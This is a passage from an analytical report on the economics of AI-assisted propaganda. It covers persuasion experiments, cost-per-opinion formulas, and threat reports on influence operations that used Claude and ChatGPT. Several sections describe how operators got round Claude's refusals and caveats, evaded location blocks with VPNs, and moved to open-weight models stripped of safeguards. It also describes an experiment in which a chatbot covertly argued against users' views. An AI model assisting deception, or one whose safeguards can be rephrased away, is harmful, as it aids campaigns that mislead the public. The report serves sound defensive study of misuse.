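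Guardrails may also have contributed to the delay. Schmidt and Koch instructed the model to put its safeguards and quality guidelines ahead of the user's own input. Some participants wanted to express anger or direct disagreement, but the suggestions tended towards empathy. Rewriting the suggestions could have taken extra time, which would slow down legitimate users. Schmidt and Koch didn't test the tool without those instructions, so the amount of extra time is unknown.

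## Whether readers believe the output

A cheap post saves a propagandist money only if it works about as well on readers as the post it replaces. The usable-output rate *p* in the cost formula counts all usable drafts as equal. If machine-written posts changed half as many minds as hand-written ones, an operation would need to reach twice as many people for the same result. That difference wouldn't show up in *p*, but experiments on readers can measure it.

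### GPT-3 against real propaganda

In December 2021, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues compared articles written by GPT-3 with six real propaganda articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns, probably by Iran or Russia (*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, 2024). For each topic, they gave GPT-3 a sentence or two stating the original article's main point, and three unrelated propaganda articles as examples of style. GPT-3 wrote three articles per topic.

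The 8,221 American participants said whether they agreed with the main claim of each original, such as that Saudi Arabia had promised to help fund the US–Mexico border wall. Each person answered for four topics without reading anything and for two after reading an article.

| What participants had read on the topic | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4% |
| Real propaganda | 47.4% |
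| GPT-3, all 18 articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3, without two articles that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3, with better-written prompts | 46.4% |
| GPT-3, better prompts and the best of three articles | 52.7% |

The unedited GPT-3 articles raised agreement by 19 percentage points, 83% of the 23-point increase from real propaganda. After a person removed the two articles that did not make the intended point, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

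Musser cited this experiment on usability. Two of the 18 articles were rejected, which implies a *p* of 89%. If "usable" means as persuasive as the original, *p* was at most 83%, because at least three of the articles did significantly worse. Both figures are far above Musser's break-even point of 25%.

The 52.7% in the last row is probably too favourable to GPT-3. The researchers used the survey answers to pick the best article on each topic, so some of the winners may have come out on top by chance, and a propagandist would have to choose without those answers. The researchers also did not select the real propaganda this way. Keeping one article in three would reduce *p* to 33%, so the operator would pay for three reviewed drafts per article.

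Participants answered right after reading a single article. Many had probably never thought about who would fund the wall, so they had no firm opinion to give up. The experiment is better evidence that GPT-3 could be as persuasive as ordinary propaganda than that either would change minds for long.

Text can also pass as human without persuading anyone. In Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), *Can Humans Tell?*, 1,054 participants could not reliably distinguish news written by six language models from news written by people, even when the model was small enough to run on a home computer. Williams and colleagues found that readers often took AI-written election posts for human. They also describe an earlier experiment that tested belief more directly, in which 697 participants were slightly worse at recognising false tweets written by GPT-3 (a score of 0.89) than false tweets written by people (0.92).

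### Newer models in conversation

Models have improved greatly since GPT-3, and they can now answer a reader's objections. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested several newer models against skilled human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In the first three of four experiments, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted for a median of 14 minutes and rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

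| Persuader | Average shift in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. Letting 43 of them practise against the AI didn't significantly improve their results. The AI's advantage over these coached debaters disappeared only when the researchers limited it to human message length and speed.

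The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 under the limits. Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also very poor at noticing inaccuracy, as the share of false claims barely correlated (0.05) with their sense that the other side had made things up.

Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. If the relationship is causal, a guardrail that blocked every false claim would do little to make a propagandist less persuasive when enough true claims support the same conclusion. A request for true but one-sided arguments is also ordinary advocacy, so there is little reason for a model to refuse it.

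In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to a charity. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence. Conversation can therefore change behaviour as well as survey answers, though giving away part of a small bonus is easier than changing a vote.

Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed many of the participants again five to ten months later and found that most of the effect had faded. The AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. A campaign that needs results on election day would have to hold its conversations shortly before the vote or repeat them.

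An operator who switches to a weaker model may lose some persuasive power. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, summarise an earlier experiment led by Hackenburg, with nearly 77,000 participants and 19 models. Each tenfold increase in a model's computing power added only about 1.6 points of persuasion. This suggests an operator would lose little persuasive power by using an open-weight model slightly behind the frontier.

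### Personalisation and invented statistics

One concern about AI propaganda is that a model could tailor its argument to each reader. The evidence that this works is mixed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) contrasts Matz and colleagues, who found in 2024 that messages tailored to a reader's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, with Hackenburg's earlier experiment, which found only small effects.

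In *Tailored Truths*, Timm, Talele and Haimes (2025) tested personalisation combined with fabrication. Each of 33 participants debated GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, four times and read two fixed arguments, one written by a person and one by the model. Few people have firm views on the topics, which included space tourism. The researchers recorded how often participants moved towards the side the argument supported.

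| Type of argument | Chance of moving the participant |
|---|---|
| Fixed text by a person | 32% |
| Fixed text by the model | 46% |
| Debate, no special strategy | 43% |
| Debate with invented statistics | 44% |
| Debate with personalisation | 34% |
| Debate with both | 51% |

In the last type, one copy of the model suggested how to appeal to the participant, a second invented suitable statistics and a third wrote the reply. The debates that were only personalised did worse than the plain ones, perhaps because the model used much of each reply to sympathise with the participant and restate their view.

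With 33 participants, each percentage has a margin of error of about 17 points, so the results are compatible with no difference between any of the strategies. The debate that used both strategies was also the only one in which three copies of the model planned each reply. In the study, GPT-4o-mini readily invented realistic statistics and sources when instructed to, and an operator could use these whether or not they add much persuasion.

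### Persuasion in ordinary use

The experiments so far paid people to read or talk about a subject the researchers chose. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people choose their own subjects. They built a chatbot with web search and other common features, and 3,160 registered voters in three US states used it for four weeks before the experiment began.

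For the next eight weeks, some participants had a version that quietly argued against their view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. The rest had the ordinary version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a monthly payment of $1,500 by 1 percentage point (95% interval −1.6 to 3.7), while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive index of three questions, the covert persuasion had an effect of 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation had an effect of 0.36.

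One reason for the gap is that the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of participants never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers added features halfway through that steered people towards economic topics. The estimated effect on people who did receive the arguments was still only 0.068 standard deviations. The covert remarks were short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in open conversations.

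Timing explains another part of the gap, because participants answered immediately after the open conversation, whereas a covert remark could be weeks old by the time they answered. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the arguments in the previous 24 hours, the estimated effect of receiving them was 0.14 standard deviations, or two-fifths of the open conversation's effect. That group was not random, so the estimate is rough, but it fits the fading over time that Hackenburg and colleagues found.

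The covert version also made users slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it. A company whose chatbot argued more forcefully might therefore lose customers. But Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions, and further training could have made the model more persuasive.

A propagandist with fake accounts can't rewrite a popular chatbot's instructions, so the experiment doesn't measure that kind of operation directly. But such an operation has the same difficulty getting people to engage with its subject, and a survey that pays people to engage removes that difficulty.

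In a separate survey experiment, Velez and colleagues compared the chatbot's two underlying models. A single conversation about basic income moved opinion by 0.56 standard deviations with the open-weight DeepSeek V3.2 and by 0.82 with Claude Sonnet 5. The difference could be due to chance. If it is real, an operator who switched from Claude to DeepSeek would lose almost a third of the effect, whereas a loss of 1% to 5% seems realistic for short posts. Guardrails on the best commercial models may therefore matter more for conversations than for short posts.

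### When a model stands in for the reader

Recruiting thousands of readers is expensive, so researchers often ask a language model to rate how convincing or dangerous a text is. *Beyond Surface Judgments* (Xu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared eight such models with people, using 290 articles and 2,043 human ratings. The models generally scored the articles more harshly than readers did, and their rankings matched readers' rankings only weakly. The models also gave more weight to logical rigour and penalised emotional language more strongly.

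The model judges agreed with one another much more than with people, so averaging several models' scores would make a rating look more reliable without bringing it much closer to readers' reactions.

*Beyond Belief* (2026) found a similarly weak match between a judge model's scores and human ratings of trustworthiness, with a correlation of 0.22 across 180 texts. Two people also compared each pair of texts in which the judge had accepted one and rejected the other. In the 46 pairs where they agreed on which text looked more trustworthy, they chose the accepted one 63% of the time. This was not a statistically significant difference from the 50% expected from guessing.

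Models do better at some narrower tasks. *Evaluation of LLM Vulnerabilities to Being Misused for Personalized Disinformation Generation* (2024) used a model to rate how well texts were tailored to an audience. The ratings correlated with human ones on a small sample, but the study didn't test whether the texts persuaded anyone. In GlobalLies and InfoOps Bench, judge models were mostly used to classify whether a model had complied, and they matched human judgments about 90% of the time. The compliance rates in both studies don't depend on predicting how readers would react.

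Ratings of danger are less dependable. A judge biased against emotional writing could give a low score to an angry post that readers would find convincing. An operator who uses a second model to screen drafts has the same problem. The screening would be cheap, but it might discard the most persuasive posts and keep dull ones.

Even a judge that matched human ratings perfectly might not predict changes of opinion. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, note that people's ratings of a message's persuasiveness rarely correlate with how much it persuades. They criticise OpenAI for relying mainly on such ratings when it assessed its o1 model. Measuring persuasion requires asking people for their opinion before and after they read the text, or comparing readers' opinions with those of a group that didn't read it.

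### Cost per text, per person and per opinion

Estimates of how much AI saves propagandists often conflate three costs. Let *C* be the cost of producing a text, *n* the number of people who see it, *E* the cost of showing it to each person, and *d* the share of those people whose opinion it changes.

- The cost per text is *C*.
- The cost per person reached is *E* + *C*/*n*.
- The cost per opinion changed is (*E* + *C*/*n*)/*d*.

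In the earlier example, a post cost 40 cents by hand and 9 cents with an unmonitored model. Suppose the operator pays to show it to 1,000 people at 5 cents each, the price campaign professionals gave Chen and colleagues for video advertising in the 2024 US election. Suppose also that it changes the opinion of one viewer in 2,000, the lasting effect Chen and colleagues assumed for such an advertisement. The table compares this with an unadvertised post that 100 people see from a fake account, which adds one cent to the cost of each post.

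| Cost | By hand | With the model | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per text | $0.40 | $0.09 | 78% |
| Per person reached, paid advertising | $0.0504 | $0.0501 | 0.6% |
| Per opinion changed, paid advertising | $100.80 | $100.18 | 0.6% |
| Per person reached, fake account | $0.0041 | $0.0010 | 76% |
| Per opinion changed, fake account | $8.20 | $2.00 | 76% |

An operator who pays for advertising spends nearly all the money on reaching an audience, so cheaper writing barely lowers the total cost, and a small loss of persuasiveness matters much more. If the model's post were 17% less persuasive, as GPT-3's unedited articles were, each changed opinion would cost about $121, and the operator would do better to pay a writer.

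For the fake account, using the model lowers the cost of each changed opinion by almost as much as it lowers the cost of producing the posts, because reaching the audience costs almost nothing. But this depends on people seeing the posts. With ten viewers instead of 100, each changed opinion costs $82 if the posts are written by hand and $20 if the model writes them. The assumed effect on readers' opinions may also be too high for a stranger's post.

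Guardrails also add more to the cost per opinion changed with the fake account than with paid advertising. If the model refused half of all requests, a post would cost 18 cents. That would add $1.80 per opinion changed with the fake account and 18 cents with paid advertising. An operator who could switch to the 10-cent open-weight model would pay only about 20 cents more with the fake account and 2 cents more with paid advertising.

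#### Conversations have an audience of one

A conversation reaches one person, so *n* is 1 and the cost of writing isn't spread across several readers. Hackenburg and colleagues paid debaters £30 an hour and the people they tried to persuade about £12. For a 14-minute conversation, that comes to £7 and £2.80, leaving out bonuses, preparation and questionnaires. Replacing the debater with a model that costs a few pence to run cuts the total by 71%, from £9.80 to about £2.84, of which £2.80 pays for the listener's time. The model was also more persuasive, so the cost per point of opinion change falls by 81%.

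Timm and colleagues calculated that their most persuasive debate cost $0.0045 to run, so $100 would pay for about 22,000 debates. This excludes the cost of recruiting participants. Chen and colleagues spent $199.74 on Facebook and Instagram advertisements for a political chatbot and got 55 conversations, or $3.63 each. At that rate, recruiting people for 22,000 debates would cost about $80,000.

Chen and colleagues also estimated the cost per persuaded voter. In their survey experiments, which had 10,417 participants in total, chatbots were about as persuasive as videos of human advocates or real campaign advertisements. One conversation increased support for a policy by about 13 percentage points immediately and 5 points after five weeks. They used the 5-point increase as the chatbot's lasting effect.

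| Method | Cost per view or conversation | Assumed effect, in percentage points | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video advertisements on YouTube | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, with advertisements to find users | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, with advertisements and a $1 reward | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, with paid survey participants | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

The chatbot looks cheaper partly because Chen and colleagues assumed that it would keep all of its survey effect in the real world, while advertisements would keep only 1%, the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they consulted. The median expert expected advertisements to keep 14%, which would put their cost at about $7 per persuaded voter. If the chatbot also kept only 14%, the version with unpaid users would cost about $526 per persuaded voter.

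The cheapest method is also hard to expand. The survey company had about 110,000 active US users, enough to persuade perhaps 5,500 voters. Advertisements could reach far more people, but fewer than 1% of those who saw them sent the chatbot at least two messages.

The computing for each conversation with an unpaid user cost only 5 cents. Running the model for free would lower the cost per persuaded voter from $74 to $73, and a guardrail that doubled the computing cost would raise it to $75.

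## What operations caught in use show

Influence operations that investigators have caught can help check these calculations, because their operators pay real wages and face real guardrails. The best measurement comes from DCWeekly, a Russian-linked website that posed as an American news outlet. In *Generative Propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) compared the site's articles from before and after it adopted AI.

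### DCWeekly before and after it adopted AI

Until 20 September 2023, DCWeekly copied articles word for word from a few other sites, mainly the hyperpartisan Gateway Pundit and the Russian broadcaster RT, and swapped in its own name. After that date the wording was new, but the facts, quotations and pictures still matched stories published elsewhere on the same day, many of them by Fox News or Russian state media. Text left in through careless editing showed that AI was rewriting the stories. One article carried a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it, and others contained notes explaining that the text favoured Republicans or took a cynical tone towards NATO. Leftover text also showed that a model had scored source articles for importance, so AI probably helped to choose stories as well as rewrite them.

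The researchers downloaded DCWeekly's archive before the BBC exposed the site in December 2023, and analysed 22,889 articles from April to November. The site published 2.4 times as many articles a day after the switch. Output had slumped in the two months before the switch, which would have made the increase look larger, so the researchers used the busier months before the slump as their baseline.

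We can attribute the increase to AI only if we assume the site would otherwise have carried on as before. But the operators may also have hired staff or received more money that September, and the slump suggests something was already changing. A similar site that kept copying articles during the same months would have made a useful comparison, but the study covers only one site.

If the operators' budget stayed the same, the cost per article fell by 58%. That is close to the 67% Musser expected from a good model, but Musser was comparing the model with writing by hand. DCWeekly had been copying articles, so AI can't have saved the site much writing. It probably raised output by letting the site use more sources, since a model could translate Russian stories and give Fox News articles the slant the operators wanted.

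Wack and colleagues also reported a wider range of topics, based on how much individual articles mixed them. They used software to estimate how much of each article belonged to each of 28 topics, then calculated the article's entropy, which is zero for an article on a single topic and rises as the article spreads over more of them. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. This doesn't show that the site as a whole covered more topics, since a site with 28 articles, each on a different topic, would have an average entropy of zero.

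A second classifier scored articles from June and October on particular subjects. The average score rose from 0.29 to 0.69 for guns and from 0.61 to 0.83 for crime, but fell from 0.57 to 0.39 for US domestic news. Hamas attacked Israel less than three weeks after the switch, but the scores for guns and crime still rose when the researchers controlled for mentions of Israel and Ukraine. The change of sources could explain the rise, because Fox News may cover more crime than the sites DCWeekly had copied before.

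For the survey, the researchers randomly chose ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and showed them to 880 American adults. Articles from both periods substantially increased agreement with their main claims. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and participants found the site equally credible in both periods. With only ten articles per period, a few unusually strong or weak ones could hide a moderate difference. The older articles were written by established partisan outlets, which made them a high standard for the AI versions to come close to.

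Most of this content was background that made DCWeekly look like a real newspaper. The site's main purpose was to spread more than a dozen invented stories, largely about Ukrainian corruption. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated one story's claim that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. The study describes these stories as carefully crafted and doesn't attribute them to AI. AI may therefore save an operation like this money on thousands of filler articles, while a few stories written by people cause most of the harm.

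### Nine operations that used Claude

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes nine influence operations. The table shows what each operator used Claude for, how Anthropic found the operator, and the operation's category on the Breakout Scale. Category 1 means content stayed within one community on one platform, and higher categories mean it spread further.

| Operation, as Anthropic attributes it | What Claude did | How Anthropic found it | Category |
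|---|---|---|---|
| Russian-run radio propaganda in the Central African Republic | Wrote scripts, posts and staff contracts | Outside tip | 4 |
| French advertising agency with about 70 fake news sites | Wrote and rewrote articles | Own investigation | 2 |
| Turkish company's election platform for Malaysia | Built tools for targeting voters and running fake accounts | Own detection | 2 |
| Four people producing content for Russian state media | Drafted articles, captions and voiceovers | Own detection | Not given |
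| Three Iranian state institutions | Planned campaigns and adapted official bulletins | Own investigation | 3 |
| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | Wrote headlines, stories and image prompts | Own investigation | 3 |
| Exiled Iranian opposition movement | Impersonated an activist in live chats | Own investigation | 2 |
| Posts praising a Kenyan minister | Wrote batches of fifty posts | Tip from OpenAI | 1 |
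| Campaign by officials of the United Arab Emirates | Drafted UN testimony and profiled politicians | Own investigation | 3 |

Outsiders alerted Anthropic to two of the nine operations. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates Russian mercenaries, supplied the tip about the Central African Republic. Anthropic's own systems may have missed both operations before the tips.

#### What Claude refused

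Anthropic describes refusals in only two of the nine cases. In the Central African Republic, the operator wanted to name real people as militants to provoke the security forces into acting against them. Claude refused to name them, and the operator then attributed the claims to anonymous sources. Claude also pointed out the political bias in a scheme for scoring the radio station's staff, but the operator gave the criteria neutral names and kept using them. In the Malaysian case, Claude identified one invented dossier as material for political defamation, and the operator negotiated milder wording.

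Warnings were just as easy to get around. When Claude marked claims as unverified, one of the Russian state-media users told it to remove the caveats and present everything as confirmed.

These refusals changed what operators produced more than they reduced the amount. That change can still matter a great deal, because a false story that names someone as a militant could get that person killed, while the same story without a name is much less dangerous. A compliance rate or a cost per post would not reflect this difference.

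The other seven case descriptions mention no refusals, though there may have been some. Some of the requests were hard to distinguish from legitimate work. Turning a newswire report into a broadcast caption is ordinary editing, and Claude could not easily have known who would broadcast it. The Bangladeshi operator's requests were more suspicious, since the software requested invented stories in fixed batches and its file name contained the words "fake news". Anthropic doesn't say whether Claude recognised those stories as false.

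#### A rough detection rate

The cases give a rough idea of the detection rate *λ* on a real service. The French network published at least 8,913 articles, and Anthropic traced it to a single account. If that account produced all the articles before Anthropic banned it, the detection rate was about 0.01% per article. In the earlier cost example, monitoring at that rate adds only $4,400 to a campaign of ten million posts.

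The Bangladeshi operator used 29 accounts to generate at least 1,500 headlines, 300 stories and 1,500 image prompts. Counting this as one detection gives a rate of 0.03% per item, but counting each account separately gives 0.9%. Anthropic caught both operations, so the average rate across all operations must be lower.

However, the penalty for getting caught may be much larger than two hours of work, the most that Musser allowed. Besides banning the account, Anthropic gave other companies the details of the French agency's websites and social media accounts, which they could use to take down the whole network. If rebuilding it cost $1,000, the expected penalty would be about 11 cents per article, even at a detection rate of 0.01%. For the short posts in the example, an expected penalty of about one cent was enough to make an open-weight model the cheaper choice. Sharing information with platforms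 could therefore increase the effect of monitoring more than catching a few more accounts would, if the platforms act on it.

#### Savings without a baseline

Anthropic believes its model saved several operators a lot of labour. It thinks, for instance, that the Iranian institutions would otherwise have needed a fully staffed office. But it has no figures for how these operators worked before, so this is an informed guess about uplift.

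The French and Turkish operations do fit a 2023 prediction by Goldstein and colleagues that cheap text would benefit firms selling propaganda as a service. Both companies appear to have been doing that. In Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025), an investigator at the security firm Alethea says generative AI has lowered the cost of entry enough for many more firms to offer such services. Neither source gives prices, which would be the best evidence that the firms pass the savings on to their customers.

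### A fake research centre and seven invented journalists

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes a Russian and an Iranian campaign. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026), OpenAI rated the Russian campaign's impact 5 out of 6 and the Iranian campaign's 4. Few of OpenAI's earlier cases had scored above 2.

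#### The Russian campaign

The Russian operators ran the Social Research Center, a supposed think tank in Latin America with an invented leader called Mia Clark. They recruited local researchers, who wrote most of the centre's published material and apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors, and fabricated material was a minority of the work.

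Some of the fabrications spread far. During protests in Bolivia in May, a supposed water company employee said in a fake recording that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz, and the government had to deny it. In Peru, the operators said they had impersonated an education authority and tricked schools into holding events about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. A local outlet reported that one school event was held. After a Polish news report about it, a far-right member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's supporters from entry.

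Much of this needed little help from a model. Sending schools a false letter takes very little writing, and the operators paid people to do the centre's research. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) quotes OpenAI as writing that the campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". The model made some of the work easier, including office work that the cost formulas leave out.

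Guardrails that judge each request separately do little to stop such office work, because a progress report for a manager looks harmless. But the reports gave OpenAI a detailed view of the campaign, including discussions of wages and whom to hire or fire. Darren Linvill, a co-author of the DCWeekly study, told NPR that using AI as a shortcut had helped get the operators caught. The reports are less reliable as evidence of the campaign's success, because the operators also took credit for events they had not caused.

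#### The Iranian campaign

The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish long articles about the US–Iran war and pitch them to editors. Small and medium-sized outlets, one with nearly two million Facebook followers, published or republished almost 100 of these articles between July 2025 and October 2026. At least one article needed no editor's approval because it ran in the community section of the American site Daily Kos, where anyone can post. The operators also generated batches of comments in English and Persian, which drew few likes or replies.

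A hundred articles in 15 months is fewer than seven a month, which one person could have written by hand, so the gain was probably in quality. Linvill thinks that a few years ago an Iranian operation would have found it much harder to write English that legitimate outlets would publish. The earlier cost formula would miss most of this benefit, because it compares a model with people who can already write usable posts.

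Such requests are also hard to refuse without affecting honest users. Many real journalists write in a second language and ask a chatbot to improve their English or draft a pitch. The accounts by CyberScoop, Antoniuk and NPR describe no request that ChatGPT refused in either campaign.

The planted articles and invented scandals reached more people than the fake social media accounts did, which is consistent with the argument that distribution is harder than writing. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic measured whether anyone changed their mind. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) considers it an open question whether such campaigns influence public opinion, even though AI can make them larger and better.

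### Whether operators switch models or come back

DCWeekly's successors are the clearest case of operators now working beyond the reach of commercial guardrails. In a report on a network it calls CopyCop, the security company Recorded Future (2024) says that Clemson University researchers connected DCWeekly to newly registered domains that imitated defunct American newspapers. CopyCop registered 120 more websites in three days in May 2024. In early June, Recorded Future found that social media users had shared almost none of the network's new AI-generated content.

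By September 2025, CopyCop had switched from Western AI services to its own copies of Meta's open-weight Llama 3 with the safeguards removed. Recorded Future (2025) also found that the network's targeted stories regularly got high engagement. Llama 3 was more than a year old by then, so the operators evidently didn't need one of the best models. But the engagement may owe little to the model, because pro-Russian influencers promoted the stories, and many of the stories relied on deepfakes or fake interviews with whistleblowers.

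DCWeekly's leftover text had named an OpenAI model, so this looks like the switch the cost formula predicts when an open model is nearly as good. The reason could be fear of a ban, refusals, fees or the wish to keep records away from an American company.

Operation Overload, another pro-Russian campaign, used free AI tools to produce much more content, according to RSN's *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*. An operator who relies on a free tool loses very little when its provider closes an account. The campaign then emailed hundreds of newsrooms and fact-checking organisations asking them to investigate its fakes, apparently to gain attention from their coverage. Bluesky suspended 65% of the campaign's fake accounts, while X did little. For this campaign, the response of social media companies probably mattered more than anything an AI provider could do.

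Other operators worked around location restrictions to keep using commercial models. OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia, and Anthropic blocks it from Iran, so operators there connected through virtual private networks, which hide a user's location. The Iranians also registered for Claude with foreign phone numbers. They could have downloaded an open-weight model instead. They may have considered the commercial models much better, thought they were unlikely to get caught, or chosen a familiar product. Whatever the reason, these operators did not switch as readily as a propagandist concerned only with saving money and effort would.

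#### What happened after a ban

OpenAI reported on the Russian operation "Stop News" in October 2024 and banned more of its accounts a year later, after it had returned to OpenAI's tools, according to OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025). The operators, who seemed to work for a marketing company, had also used other companies' AI tools for a different part of the work, making videos.

The Kenyan operator did something similar. OpenAI told Anthropic about someone who had returned to OpenAI's service after an earlier ban, and Anthropic then found the operator on Claude. Because the companies shared information, the operator could not stay hidden on the second service for long. Running an open-weight model at home would have avoided this kind of detection.

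Operators may use several models for reasons other than guardrails. The Bangladeshi operator had Claude write 1,500 image prompts, probably because Claude could not generate images and another model could. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that operators may use different models at different stages of their work. An operator with accounts at three companies can keep working when one bans them, so the penalty *P* is smaller than for an operator who depends on one service.

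It is often hard to tell whether an operation has returned. OpenAI found that an account in one Chinese operation had posted images also used by an earlier operation, but considered this too little evidence to prove a connection. A group that came back with new accounts and images would look like a new group, so the number of known returns is a minimum.

None of these reports describes an operation that stopped for good after a ban. But if one did stop, investigators would have nothing further to find and might not notice. Counting the operations that came back therefore doesn't show how often bans work. To learn that, a provider would need to follow the banned operators' websites and social media accounts for months and record whether their output fell.

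### What people who make political content say

Reports on covert operations give a one-sided picture of how people use AI in politics. Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India around the 2024 elections for a study also titled *Generative Propaganda*. In Taiwan they spoke with people who defend against manipulation, such as fact-checkers, journalists and officials. In India they also interviewed influencers, political consultants and other content creators. They found that deception was not the main use of AI.

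The researchers sorted AI portrayals of politicians by whether they flattered or attacked the person and whether the use of AI was obvious or hidden.

| | Obvious use of AI | Hidden use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering | A politician's face on a dancing rapper | A speech dubbed into other languages with the candidate's approval |
| Attacking | Opposition leaders inserted into a film scene about failure | A speech altered to include controversial remarks |

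Only the last of these four is a deepfake in the usual sense, and it was uncommon. One Indian consultant made a picture of a candidate more cartoonish so that nobody would take it for real. Viewers who liked the message did not care that it looked fake. A guardrail that checks whether content is false would not stop such a picture, and arguably shouldn't.

Defenders in Taiwan were mainly concerned about volume. They described floods of posts that promoted some narratives and drowned out others, often without stating anything false. Small mistakes in converting simplified Chinese characters to traditional ones used to give mainland operations away, but AI helps remove these mistakes.

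An Indian influencer said campaigns had ChatGPT write their captions because people who write them by hand tend to repeat themselves, and fact-checkers notice the repetition and expose the posts as paid spam. The campaigns still paid people to post the captions because labour was cheap. This supports the idea that some operators value varied wording more than the time a model saves, and suggests that cheap labour and AI can complement each other.

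#### Guardrails from the users' side

Daepp and colleagues found that guardrails restrained casual users but not people with technical skills, who ran open models on their own computers. During a border conflict in India, the AI images that ordinary people circulated showed nothing more graphic than cartoon blood, which is consistent with image generators' limits on violence. But the skilled users also made easy-to-use software from open models, which eventually gave casual users alternatives to the guarded tools.

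Indian fact-checkers saw fewer voice clones made with ElevenLabs, a commercial voice generator, after it began charging for the feature, though this was their impression rather than a count. The fee was only $1 a month, which hardly matters in the cost formula, but paying it linked each user to an identifiable payment account. Users seem to have feared being traced, which suggests that identity checks might deter domestic users more than refusals do. Such checks would work less well against a foreign agency with false papers, and governments could abuse the records to pursue critics.

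The interviews also have limits. A consultant with a public reputation is unlikely to admit to running a covert smear campaign, so the study probably understates deception. The researchers interviewed no content creators in Taiwan, where foreign operations were the greater worry. They did the fieldwork before the end of June 2024, and models have improved greatly since then. Still, the creators' accounts cover legal and openly political uses of AI that providers have no reason to mention in their threat reports.

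### Which operations the reports miss

Providers see only the people who use their own services, catch only some of those who misuse them, and choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its cases are "the most notable and novel" it has found, not typical misuse, so we can infer little from them about the average operation.

The operations that providers catch can differ greatly from operations as a whole. In a hypothetical set of 100 operations, 40 run open-weight models on their own machines, 30 use commercial models carelessly and 30 use them carefully. If providers catch half of the careless operations and a tenth of the careful ones, they find 15 careless operations and three careful ones. Careless operations would then make up 83% of the known cases but only 30% of the total, and the 40 that run their own models wouldn't appear at all.

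The same bias affects any judgement about guardrails. If strict guardrails drove half of the operators using commercial models to open models, providers would find fewer operations, just as they would if the guardrails had stopped those operations. Outside investigators can sometimes tell which has happened, as Recorded Future did with CopyCop, because they start from the published content rather than the account that produced it.

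The effect of selection on reported reach is less clear. A provider may ban an operation before it has built an audience, so low reach can result from the ban itself. But operations with large audiences attract journalists and other investigators, who may pass tips to providers. Providers also benefit from showing that they catch misuse early and that it does little harm, although they do publish unflattering cases, as OpenAI's two high ratings show.

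Outside tips are a partial remedy, but some of their sources are disappearing. Axios reported in August 2025 that the FBI, the State Department and the US cybersecurity agency CISA had each cut the offices that exchanged information with companies about foreign operations.

A method that biologists use to count animals could give a rough estimate of how many operations providers miss. Suppose a provider finds 20 operations on its service, and journalists searching independently find 10 that used the same service. If 4 are on both lists, the provider has found 40% of the journalists' cases. If it has also found 40% of all operations on its service, there are about 50 in total, and it has missed about 30.

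The estimate is valid only if the two searches are independent. Tips make the lists overlap more than they would by chance, so the true total would be higher than 50. Investigators would also have to record how each search first found each case, which published reports describe only in general terms. The method counts only operations on that provider's service, so it would not show how many others had moved to open-weight models.
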